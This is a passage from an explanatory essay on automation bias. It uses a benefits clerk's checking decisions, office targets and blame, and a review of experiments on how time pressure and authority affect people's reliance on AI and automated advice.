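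Checking ability can also decline with disuse. Bainbridge argued that people retain working knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators who had run a plant by hand could use those skills to supervise its automation, but their successors would never acquire them. In the worked example, a fall in *d* from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the value of a check from 3 to 2, which is enough to make the clerk stop checking and so get even less practice. Bainbridge also argued that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely have to step in.

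An order to pay attention won't necessarily help. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Employers had long made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A box the clerk must tick to confirm reading the payslips has the same weakness.

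### Who bears the loss

The rule includes only the clerk's own loss, which may be much smaller than the harm done. When the office wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant may miss a rent payment, while the clerk gets a note from the appeals team.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the gap with invented figures, in which an AI succeeds at a task 65% of the time and a worker 75% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. A moderately efficient worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors saves 2.5 units of effort by handing over the task without checking the result, and loses 1.4 in expected results, a net gain of 1.1. The institution loses 2.6 in expected results and values the saved effort at only 0.75, a net loss of 1.85. The worker can therefore gain from deferring while the institution loses, even if the worker is neither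 biased nor mistaken about the AI.

Some organisations widen the gap by treating some mistakes more harshly than others. A clerk who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the software, but one who overrides a correct recommendation has to defend a personal judgement. The simple rule leaves this out. Suppose the clerk wrongly overrides one checked file in 200. If that mistake also loses 100 units, the value of each check falls by 0.5, from 3 to 2.5, and checking is still worthwhile. If the office punishes a wrong override three times as heavily, the value falls to 1.5 and the clerk stops checking. Targets can have the same effect, because an override usually takes longer to write up than an agreement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding should not harm people's careers in workplaces that measure them by output.

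Organisations can also put too much blame on the person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of its cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, misjudged it, and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Their actions made the accident worse, but early news coverage concentrated on human error and gave much less attention to the control room's design or to managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

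Fear of such blame raises *L*, so it may make people more careful where a check has a good chance of finding the error. But if *d* is only 0.1, the loss would have to exceed 400 before a check costing 2 became worthwhile. Heavy blame can also weaken everyone else's incentive to make checking easier. A manager who knows that the clerk will answer for a wrong refusal has less reason to allow time for checking, and the supplier has less reason to put the payslips on the same screen.

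### How saved time becomes time pressure

A clerk can easily spare five minutes to check payslips on a quiet afternoon, but much less easily when every check keeps another claimant waiting. How often that happens depends largely on how the office responds to its software.

Suppose an office receives 120 files an hour and has ten clerks, who each spend five minutes on a file. New software then recommends an outcome for each file, and the clerks begin to confirm the ones that look easy immediately. The table omits the few seconds each confirmation takes.

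| Share of files checked | Average time per file | Files per clerk per hour | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 minutes | 12 | 10 |
| 60% | 3 minutes | 20 | 6 |
| 40% | 2 minutes | 30 | 4 |
| 30% | 1.5 minutes | 40 | 3 |

When the clerks skip the check on four files in ten, each can finish twenty files an hour. The manager sees the higher output, makes twenty the target and doesn't replace the next four people who leave. The original ten clerks could still have checked every file, but now that there are six, anyone who does so leaves eight claimants waiting each hour. On busy days the clerks skip a few more checks, and the manager concludes that they can handle more files and raises the target again. By the bottom row, the clerk has the forty files and ninety seconds per file described at the start of this account.

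Deference saved time, and the office used the saving to raise the target and cut staff. The resulting time pressure made further deference necessary. Every clerk in the table checks twelve files an hour throughout, so none has become lazier, and nobody has ordered them to stop checking.

The savings also appear sooner than the costs. Output figures rise within the week, while errors return months later as appeals, perhaps to a different department's budget. Lijo calculates the difference for errors that take ten hours to put right. A worker who believes an AI to be ten times more reliable than it is can appear to save about 12 minutes per task. Once someone has dealt with the additional errors, the work takes 33.5 minutes longer overall than it would have with an accurate belief. (This assumes that the AI errs often enough for even the overconfident worker to do some checking.)

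Vaughan documents similar pressure at NASA. The agency cut its safety workforce while shuttle flights were becoming more frequent, and it moved more oversight to contractors to save money. The internal safety staff got their funding and authority from the organisation they were supposed to check. Vaughan also faults the first official investigation for blaming NASA's managers while largely ignoring the White House and congressional decisions that had limited their budgets. Likewise, the manager of a benefits office may want to keep ten clerks but have money for only six.

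The problem is worse when AI produces the work as well as the recommendation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that AI agents can write more code without increasing people's capacity to review it. It cites a report that a system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week, which people still review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation". Repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before a failure exposes it.

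None of these works follows a single office through the whole loop, from time saved to a higher target to weaker checking. An office could also avoid the loop by keeping its ten clerks and letting them spend the saved time on difficult files, but it would give up the software's most visible financial benefit.

### When deferring is the right choice

Sometimes the clerk is right not to check. The rule identifies those cases only if *L* covers the losses of claimants and the office as well as the clerk's, *c* includes delay to other people, and *p* comes from evidence. Suppose an independent audit finds that the software is wrong in 1% of routine files, and each error causes a total loss of 100 units to everyone affected. The expected benefit of a check is then 0.6 units, but *c* is 2, so the clerk should confirm the file and move on to one that needs more thought.

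A person who seldom checks a reliable system is therefore not necessarily complacent. Lee and See describe the view that such a person may be striking the best available balance between the time and effort of monitoring and the chance of failure. Even the best balance will let some errors through, so finding one afterwards does not show that the person should have checked.

Deference can also be justified when delay would do serious harm, most obviously in emergencies. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. So urgency justifies accepting a machine's decision only if someone tested the machine beforehand. If nobody did, a person with no time to check the decision may still be able to choose the less dangerous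 course or the one that is easier to reverse.

More accurate AI often makes deference more reasonable, but the public may not see fewer mistakes. In Lijo's model, a sensible worker checks a better AI less, so the work gets faster, but the share of tasks that go out with an uncaught error stays the same until the AI is good enough to need no checking. Huang and colleagues find that a better AI can even lower quality, because workers who do the task efficiently but check poorly may switch from doing it themselves to accepting the AI's output unread.

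When the error rate is uncertain, it is safer to assume it is high. With Lijo's figures, overestimating the AI's reliability tenfold adds 33.5 minutes per task, while underestimating it tenfold adds only about seven, because an unnecessary check takes minutes but a missed error takes hours to repair.

### Where the same habit fails

A clerk who habitually confirms recommendations applies a single value of *p* to every file, which is a mistake when some files are much riskier than others. Suppose 980 of every 1,000 claims are routine, and the software gets 1% of them wrong. The other 20 come from people with irregular earnings, and the software gets 30% of those wrong. The overall error rate is about 1.6%, so under the rule the clerk would check nothing. Yet checking one of the 20 unusual files is worth 18, nine times its cost, and those files contain well over a third of all the errors. The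 clerk would see only one of them in every fifty files, too few to learn the difference from experience. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between what a system does well and what it does badly.

A different problem arises when conditions change, because a long record of success reflects only past conditions. Suppose a clerk has handled 500 files and checked only the first ten. Having noticed no errors, the clerk counts all 500 as correct. An employer database then changes its format, and the software begins to misread wages. Based on that count, the clerk would have to learn of 17 errors before checking seemed worthwhile again. A clerk who had counted only the ten checked files would need to learn of just one. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that checking a very accurate system is valuable less for catching errors than for keeping people's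 trust in line with its performance. The simple rule leaves out this benefit because it counts only what a check does for the current file.

The gap between what is sensible for one clerk and what is sensible for the office is largest when the same error affects many decisions. Suppose the office processes 10,000 files, and a single software fault causes 100 of them to be wrongly refused. Each file has a 1% chance of error, so a check is worth 0.6 units but costs 2, and each clerk is right to think it a poor use of time. But someone who recognises the fault in one file can lead the office to all the others. If clerks checked 500 files chosen at random, there would be a 95% chance that at least one clerk would find the fault. Those checks would cost 1,000 units and save about 9,500 on average, provided the office could still reverse the refusals. No clerk acting alone has a reason to do them,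 because the clerk bears the full cost of each check and would answer for only one of the 100 refusals. The office therefore has to assign the checks to someone and allow time for them in that person's quota.

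## Experiments on time pressure

A deadline leaves people less time to spare for checking, so under the checking rule it should lead them to check less. Psychologists test this by giving some people less time than others. Their results seem to conflict, partly because "relying more on the system" can mean accepting more advice, searching less before accepting it, or accepting more wrong advice.

These effects can occur separately. On a busy day, the benefits clerk might open three sets of payslips instead of twelve but still change one outcome in forty. The clerk would then be searching less but accepting the same share of recommendations. The clerk may also have accepted more wrong recommendations, depending on what the nine unopened sets contained.

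### Advice before or after a first look

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) asked people to screen X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 seconds per image in some trials and 9 in others. Some participants worked alone, some had a highly reliable decision support system, and some had a much less reliable one. In the first experiment, the system gave its advice before people inspected the image. In the second, it gave its advice after they had inspected it but before they made a final decision.

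In the experiment where the advice came first, the shorter time limit worsened performance whether or not people had a system to help them. In the other experiment, where the advice came after people had looked for themselves, the shorter limit worsened performance only for those working alone. Perhaps people who had already formed a view could use the advice to correct it, but other differences between the two experiments may have played a part.

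This study's abstract reports that time pressure lowered performance. It does not report that people relied less on automation, although Rosbach and colleagues cite the study as evidence of this. A hurried screener can follow as much advice as before and still make more mistakes on the remaining bags. The study therefore only weakly supports the claim that pressure reduces reliance, but other experiments below support that claim better.

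### Searching less

To track how much of each image participants examined before answering, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, greyed out the image after a fifth of a second. Participants then had to move a small window over it with the mouse to see what was underneath, which recorded how much they had uncovered.

The 45 novice participants each screened 240 bags for guns and knives, with either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. For half the bags, they had an automated aid that was right 85% of the time. In every 60 bags, it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon.

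Average accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five, and most of the additional errors were missed weapons. When a bag contained no weapon, people with less time uncovered less of it before deciding, which is risky because only a full search can establish that a bag is safe. People also searched these bags less when they had the aid. But the deadline's effect was not detectably larger with the aid than without it, so Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that time pressure made people depend on the aid more.

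This contrasts with experiments by Stephen Rice and colleagues from 2008 onwards, in which extreme time pressure made people follow automation more. Rieger and colleagues suggest that those experiments set much tighter limits, which may have left people little choice but to follow the automation. They also point out that their aid was only moderately reliable and that participants were slightly more accurate without it (88.3% against 86.3%), so it made sense not to depend on it.

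That second explanation fits the people with ten seconds better than those with five. Rieger and colleagues also calculated sensitivity, which measures how well someone distinguishes dangerous bags from harmless ones. Guessing scores 0, and the aid alone scored 2.59. People with ten seconds averaged 2.81, while those with five averaged 1.96. The five-second group would probably have done better to follow the aid more, but the results show no sign that they did.

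In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey used the same window technique with a highly reliable system. Participants searched for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure impaired people working alone but did not detectably impair people with the system. Participants searched less under time pressure, and also when they had the system.

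Rieger and Manzey conclude that people followed the system without checking it thoroughly. The stronger evidence is that performance held up when people had the system even though they searched less, presumably because its answers made up for what they no longer found themselves. Reduced searching alone would not support the conclusion, because anyone with less time will see less of an image.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

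Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 professionals, including 25 pathologists, on a task from their own work. More than half of the group had over 15 years' experience. Participants looked at images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a DNA test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold.

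Each expert assessed 20 images alone. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images with predictions from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half of them and often far off on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
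| Average error with the AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct first judgements lost to wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average weight on the AI's advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI reduced the average error, but its wrong advice also overturned 38 correct judgements. The study's figure of 7% is these 38 as a share of all 560 estimates made with the AI, not only of those in which the expert was right and the AI wrong.

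In another 29 cases, correct advice led an expert to abandon a wrong judgement. So although the AI improved the estimates on average, more of the changes across the 25% threshold were harmful than helpful. Some of these changes might have happened anyway. An expert who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later, and the study had no group that assessed the images twice without the AI.

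The countdown did not make these reversals more frequent. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that it made them more severe, because the average error in such cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. But each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors vary a great deal. Assuming the cases are independent, the published standard deviations imply that the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6.2 points, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

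There is better evidence that the weight on advice rose, since the increase from 0.48 to 0.54 was statistically significant. But to keep every value between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight that ignores the direction of change. If an expert first estimates 30%, the AI predicts 50% and the expert then moves away from that prediction to 20%, the weight is still 0.25. A countdown could therefore raise the weight just by making estimates more erratic.

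The increase may also have been sensible. The countdown made experts less accurate when they worked alone, and people should give more weight to advice when their own judgement gets worse. Suppose the AI's typical error was 13.6 points, the same as an unhurried expert's. The ideal weight on the advice, *p*/(*p* + *a*), would then be 0.50 without the countdown and about 0.56 with it. That increase is as large as the one in the study. The AI's real error may have been different, but giving advice more weight under pressure need not be a bias.

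Experience seems to have mattered more than the countdown. The study grouped participants by experience into four bands, from under five years to over 15, and the weight they gave to advice fell by about 0.06 with each higher band. The estimated difference between the lowest and highest bands was therefore about three times the effect of the countdown, although only two participants were in the lowest band.

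An earlier paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), reports the same experiment, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation.

### More wrong advice accepted

The clearest evidence that time pressure can make people accept more wrong advice comes from Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024). In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, participants used a set of rules to choose medicine for a sick alien based on its symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior medicine worth half marks 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%.

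Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Participants under pressure saw a timer with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, though they could carry on after it ran out. Another timer showed how much of the session remained.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. The table leaves out a group that received a mixture of the two kinds of help.

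| | Bad advice followed, no timers → timers | Accuracy, no timers → timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers → timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 |
| Own answer first | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 |
| No AI | – | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 |

"Bad advice" here includes wrong and inferior medicines. The timers clearly increased how often people followed the advice when they saw it before answering. The increase was smaller when people answered first, and Swaroop and colleagues call it marginal. They randomly assigned people to the two arrangements, so their study is better evidence about the timing of advice than the comparison between Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments.

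Some of the increase may not be deference. Swaroop and colleagues counted every answer that matched bad advice, including answers people would have reached on their own. The timers made people without the AI much less accurate, so hurried people probably reached more of the same wrong answers without deferring. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because it should also have affected people who answered first.

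People who saw advice first spent 35 seconds less on each puzzle, and their accuracy was only 0.03 lower. The loss was small partly because the AI gave bad advice on only 40% of puzzles. Following a further 18% of that bad advice affects about seven puzzles in a hundred, and some of those still earned half marks. An emergency department might reasonably accept this loss of accuracy to save time on minor complaints, but hardly on a suspected heart attack.

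Under the timers, answering first took 14 seconds longer than seeing the advice first, and the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Answering first may have helped some people more than others. In an exploratory analysis of the group with mixed help, Swaroop and colleagues found that people who often followed bad advice scored 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first.

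Swaroop and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which people always answered before seeing the advice. Giving people less time for their first answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the advice, and giving them less time to reconsider that answer usually reduced it.

That result makes sense if hurried people tend to keep whatever answer they already have. They would stay with the AI's answer if they saw it first, and with their own if they had already given one, because changing either takes time. A deadline can then increase or reduce reliance on the AI, depending on which answer came first. An experiment by Rastogi and colleagues fits this account. People with more time were better able to move away from an AI's recommendation towards what they knew themselves.

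### When using the system takes time

In most of these experiments, advice appears on the screen automatically, whereas in practice people often have to spend time asking for it.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 485 people reasoning problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some problems and wrong on others. Some participants had 30 seconds for each problem, and the rest had no time limit.

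The deadline did not increase use of the chatbot. People consulted it on 53.9% of problems without a deadline and 49.9% with one. When they did consult it, they followed wrong answers 74.6% of the time without the deadline and 72.3% with it. For correct answers, the figures were 80.3% and 67.4%. These results do not support the idea that time pressure makes people defer more to the chatbot. The rate of following advice fell more for correct answers than for wrong ones, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the deadline made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

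One possible reason is that people had to type a question, wait for the answer and read it, all within 30 seconds. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered problems as wrong, and some people may have run out of time before they could use the advice. The proportion who followed wrong advice was also high from the start, which left less room for an increase.

Shaw and Nave conclude that accurate AI can protect people from the effects of time pressure. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on problems where it was right fell from 80.0% to 71.3% under the deadline. Among those who used it once or never, accuracy fell from 51.5% to 34.0%. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. By one measure, the chatbot also helped regular users just as much without the deadline as with it. In both cases, their odds of success were about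 eight times higher than on a problem that everyone had to solve without AI.

An experiment on planning missile strikes also shows that people can find it hard to start using a tool under time pressure. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked participants to match missiles to missions within five minutes. Participants could do this by hand or ask the software for a plan that would satisfy the strict requirements but probably not be the best available. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving participants 90 seconds to plan again.

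The analysis covered 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Under time pressure, their odds of using the automation more often were twice as high (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither overall performance nor the typical sequences of actions changed significantly.

This result is difficult to interpret because the new orders shortened the time but also added a second planning task, which gives people more reason to ask for help even without a deadline. Asking for a plan also doesn't mean accepting it unchanged. The best performer in the high-pressure version trusted the software enough to use its plan, then improved it by changing the assignment of a pair of missiles.

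Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others refused to use it because they did not know how it worked and expected to do better by hand. An experienced US Air Force officer, who was used to planning flights with a computer, considered the automation's plans good enough and changed his approach little under pressure. These are anecdotes from a study with only 16 participants, but they suggest that people under time pressure defer mainly to systems they already know how to use.

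### Queues and longer deadlines

Our clerk's time pressure comes from the queue, not from a ninety-second countdown on each file, and time saved on one file is available for the next. *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with this kind of pressure. Over five rounds of five minutes, participants recommended jokes to simulated customers who arrived at random. The researchers varied how busy the queue was and whether participants had a good algorithm, a poorer one or none.

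Participants were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when the queue was busy and when the algorithm was good. Compared with people who had no algorithm, they made better recommendations with the good algorithm and slightly worse ones with the poorer one.

Participants with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when the queue was busy and the algorithm was good, although working faster would have benefited them in every version of the experiment. The University of Michigan's account of the research, *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, explains that workers were reluctant to use algorithmic recommendations to make fast decisions. They might take the advice, but only after thinking about it for a while.

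When the queue was busy and the algorithm was good, this reluctance faded. In later periods, participants increasingly accepted the advice by default and worked especially quickly. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing deference grow, and the change took less than half an hour. It may also have been a reasonable response to experience, since participants had good reason to trust this algorithm.

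In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used much longer deadlines and current AI tools. They asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build web applications in either one or four hours, with any AI tools they liked. They then estimated how many steps an average person would have needed to do the AI-assisted parts by hand. The offloading score is the proportion of all the steps that the AI saved.

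Developers with one hour had an average score of 0.451, against 0.308 for those with four hours. The one-hour group also reused the AI's output more directly and had less back-and-forth with it. They kept a larger share of the AI-written code (15.2% against 5.2%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

This result is better evidence of greater AI use under pressure than of deference. Developers may have to hand over more steps to build an application in an hour, and they can still test the output. Padmakumar and colleagues also designed the study to validate their score. They assumed from earlier research that pressure increases reliance, and treated the higher score under pressure as evidence that the score works. Using the same result as strong evidence for that assumption would be circular.

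Their participants also answered ten questions about how their own programs worked. Developers with higher offloading scores generally understood their programs less well, which would make errors harder to find later. But some developers with moderate to high scores understood theirs well, because they had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task.

### When a person makes a good system worse

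In both of Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, the person and the system together mostly did worse than the system would have done alone, even though the pair had two sources of information instead of one. In their simulated medical search, this was true at every level of time pressure.

It follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no recommendations and is right with probability *a*. The person overrides a share *w* of its wrong recommendations and a share *r* of its right ones. Overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it, and overriding a right one always spoils it. The person therefore improves on the system only if

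$$(1-a)\,w > a\,r, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{w}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To improve on a system that is right 70% of the time, a person has to be at least 2.3 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. This ratio rises to 5.7 at 85% accuracy and 19 at 95%.

For example, suppose a system with 95% accuracy screens 1,000 bags and gets 50 wrong. The table compares two invented screeners.

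| | Unhurried screener | Hurried screener |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (out of 50) | 30 | 15 |
| Right recommendations overridden (out of 950) | 48 | 10 |
| Bags judged correctly by person and system together | 932 | 955 |
| Bags judged correctly by the system alone | 950 | 950 |

The hurried screener accepts more wrong recommendations than the unhurried one (35 versus 20) but still gets 23 more bags right. Someone who accepts more wrong advice can therefore do better overall if they also reject good advice less often.

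Rice and Keller found something similar in 2009, according to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. People with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under time pressure tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better. Rieger and Manzey looked for this benefit in two experiments and found it in neither, so time pressure does not reliably stop people from overriding a good system.

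The benefit also depends on which mistakes matter more. Few airports would prefer a hurried screener whose extra errors are mostly missed weapons to an unhurried one whose extra errors are mostly harmless bags sent for a second look. A simple count of correct answers gives both kinds of error the same weight.

A person and a system can also do better together than either alone. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, the AI alone had an accuracy of 0.70, and people who used it scored between 0.73 and 0.79. The AI was easier to improve on because it made more mistakes, and participants could check every recommendation against the rules on the screen. The improvement came mainly from people who seldom followed bad advice. Those who seldom followed it in the first half of the session generally still outperformed the AI in the second half, whereas those who often followed it did not.

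### Why the results differ

The table shows what each experiment found about the three effects. A dash means the main reported results do not cover that effect.

| Experiment | Pressure | Accepted more advice? | Searched less? | Accepted more wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and Manzey, luggage | 4.5 v 9 seconds | – | – | – |
| Rieger and colleagues, luggage | 5 v 10 seconds | No sign of it | Yes, in bags without a weapon | – |
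| Rieger and Manzey, medical search | High v low | – | Yes | – |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds v no limit | Yes, slightly | – | No, but errors may have been larger |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Suggested 60 seconds v no timers | – | – | Yes, when advice came first |
| Rice and Keller | Short v sufficient time | Yes | – | – |
| Shaw and Nave | 30 seconds v no limit | No | – | No |
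| Boussemart and colleagues | 90 seconds to plan again | Asked for it more | – | – |
| Snyder and colleagues | Busy v quiet queue | Yes | – | – |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | 1 v 4 hours | Handed over more work | – | – |

Both studies that recorded searching found that people searched less under time pressure, as the checking rule predicts. The evidence on whether people accept more advice under time pressure is mixed, and only one of these experiments clearly found that they accept more wrong advice.

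How people received the advice and how good the system was help to explain the differences between the experiments. Time pressure increased acceptance of bad advice most clearly when the advice was on the screen before people answered, but not when they had to question a chatbot within the time limit. People also had good reason to follow Rice and Keller's highly reliable aid and Snyder and colleagues' better algorithm, but much less reason to follow a luggage aid that was less accurate than they were.

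The severity of the time limit probably matters too, but it is hard to compare across tasks. Ten seconds is a long time to look for a gun in a suitcase, and pathologists normally estimate tumour cells quickly by eye. Thirty seconds is short for a reasoning problem when part of that time is spent typing. A more useful comparison would be how much each limit reduces people's accuracy when they work alone. The timers reduced this accuracy from 0.66 to 0.51 in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, while the countdown added less than two percentage points to the pathologists' average error.

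Averages can also hide large differences between people. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would follow bad advice late in a session from who had followed it early on. An office could therefore find little change in its average rate of agreement even though a few hurried clerks had stopped judging files altogether.

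### From countdowns to working days

The clerk's situation differs from these experiments in ways that could make deference more or less likely. The clerk can confirm ten easy files at once and spend the time saved on a difficult one, but a pathologist with a ten-second countdown on each image cannot move time between images. Countdown experiments may therefore miss both the temptation to skip easy cases and the benefit of doing so. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that real deadlines in pathology come from the number of specimens waiting.

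Most participants were also new to the task and had little at stake. Swaroop and colleagues had participants choose medicine for an alien and paid a three-dollar bonus to the best performer in each group. The pathologists were experts, but they were volunteers working without the patient's clinical background, and Rosbach and colleagues think they may have been less diligent than at work. A real clerk might check more carefully because a claimant could lose the rent money, or less carefully after 300 files in a week, from fatigue that a one-hour experiment cannot reproduce.

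None of the participants had a manager who set targets or asked why they had not followed a recommendation. In an office, the person who sets the deadline often also decides which mistakes to punish. Experiments that vary only the time limit cannot show how time pressure and a manager's authority combine.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of time pressure persist after it ends. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. When people saw the advice first, they followed bad advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people who started without timers continued to work much as they had under pressure when the timers were removed after a timed shift, including responding much faster than they had at the start.

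This carry-over may have hidden part of the effect, which is why Swaroop and colleagues assigned each person to only one condition in their second experiment. It could also have weakened the results of other studies that tested the same people under both high and low pressure, such as those by Rosbach and colleagues and Boussemart and colleagues. Practice may explain some of the carry-over, since people get faster at puzzles they have done before. If habit explains the rest, clerks might not start opening payslips again when their office lowers its target from forty files an hour to twenty.

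## Experiments on authority, blame and stakes

Managers usually set clerks' deadlines, and they can also encourage agreement with the software by assuring staff that experts have tested it, asking for a written reason whenever someone departs from it, or deciding who is held responsible for a wrong refusal. Researchers have tested several of these pressures one at a time, mainly on students and paid volunteers, and the results vary more than the term "automation bias" suggests.

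### Robots that give directions

Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fake fire in which a robot directed people to an exit. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a machine marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they sat down to fill in a survey. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers were in the conference room, artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted door they had come in by.

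All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including 13 who had watched it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. But 13 is a small sample. Even if a fifth of the population would refuse to follow such a robot, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 13 would refuse. In exploratory trials with the other volunteers, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

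Robinette's team suggests that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't test whether volunteers would also follow a person or an ordinary sign to the same exit. The volunteers may have assumed that a university would not leave a dangerous robot in its corridors, in which case they were trusting the institution behind the machine. The realism of the emergency may also have mattered, since Georgia Tech notes that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes.

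Direct orders are a stricter test of authority, because the person may want to stop. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), either a small humanoid robot or a human experimenter told people to keep renaming computer files by hand. Of those instructed by the robot, 46% continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 86% of those instructed by the human. The robot evidently had some authority, though much less than the human experimenter, and some of that authority may have come from the laboratory that put it in charge.

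### Does it help to vouch for the system?

Managers are more likely to tell staff that software has passed its tests than to order them to obey it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured the effect of such an assurance on 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters sometimes said the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and sometimes said that its testing and training were still under way. The recommendation was equally likely to be right or wrong under either description.

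Participants changed their answer after 23% of the AI's recommendations. Vouching for the AI raised this rate by only 1.7 percentage points, about half the effect of making the aircraft harder to identify. These figures understate how often participants switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them. The advice was random and there were only two possible answers, so it contradicted the participant's first answer about half the time. If participants hardly ever abandoned an answer the AI agreed with, they switched in about 46% of disagreements, and vouching raised that rate by about 3.4 points.

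The assurance mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI. People with below-average trust gave more weight to their general opinion of AI than to anything the experimenters told them about this particular system. A manager's reassuring email might therefore do little to persuade a sceptical clerk but lead a trusting one to check even less. The email might have a different effect, though, because it would come from someone the clerk knows and works for, whereas these participants read one sentence in an online survey.

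Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that military cadets deferred to AI less than the public did, even though they train in an organisation built on orders. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the public.

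Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The real gap may be wider, because these rates also count rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public only 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned roughly 10% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's.

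Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they treat as a sign of "algorithm aversion", or undue distrust. Judging from the totals, this count seems to include people who had already given the answer the AI then recommended, and so had nothing to change. If so, the figure is weak evidence of distrust.

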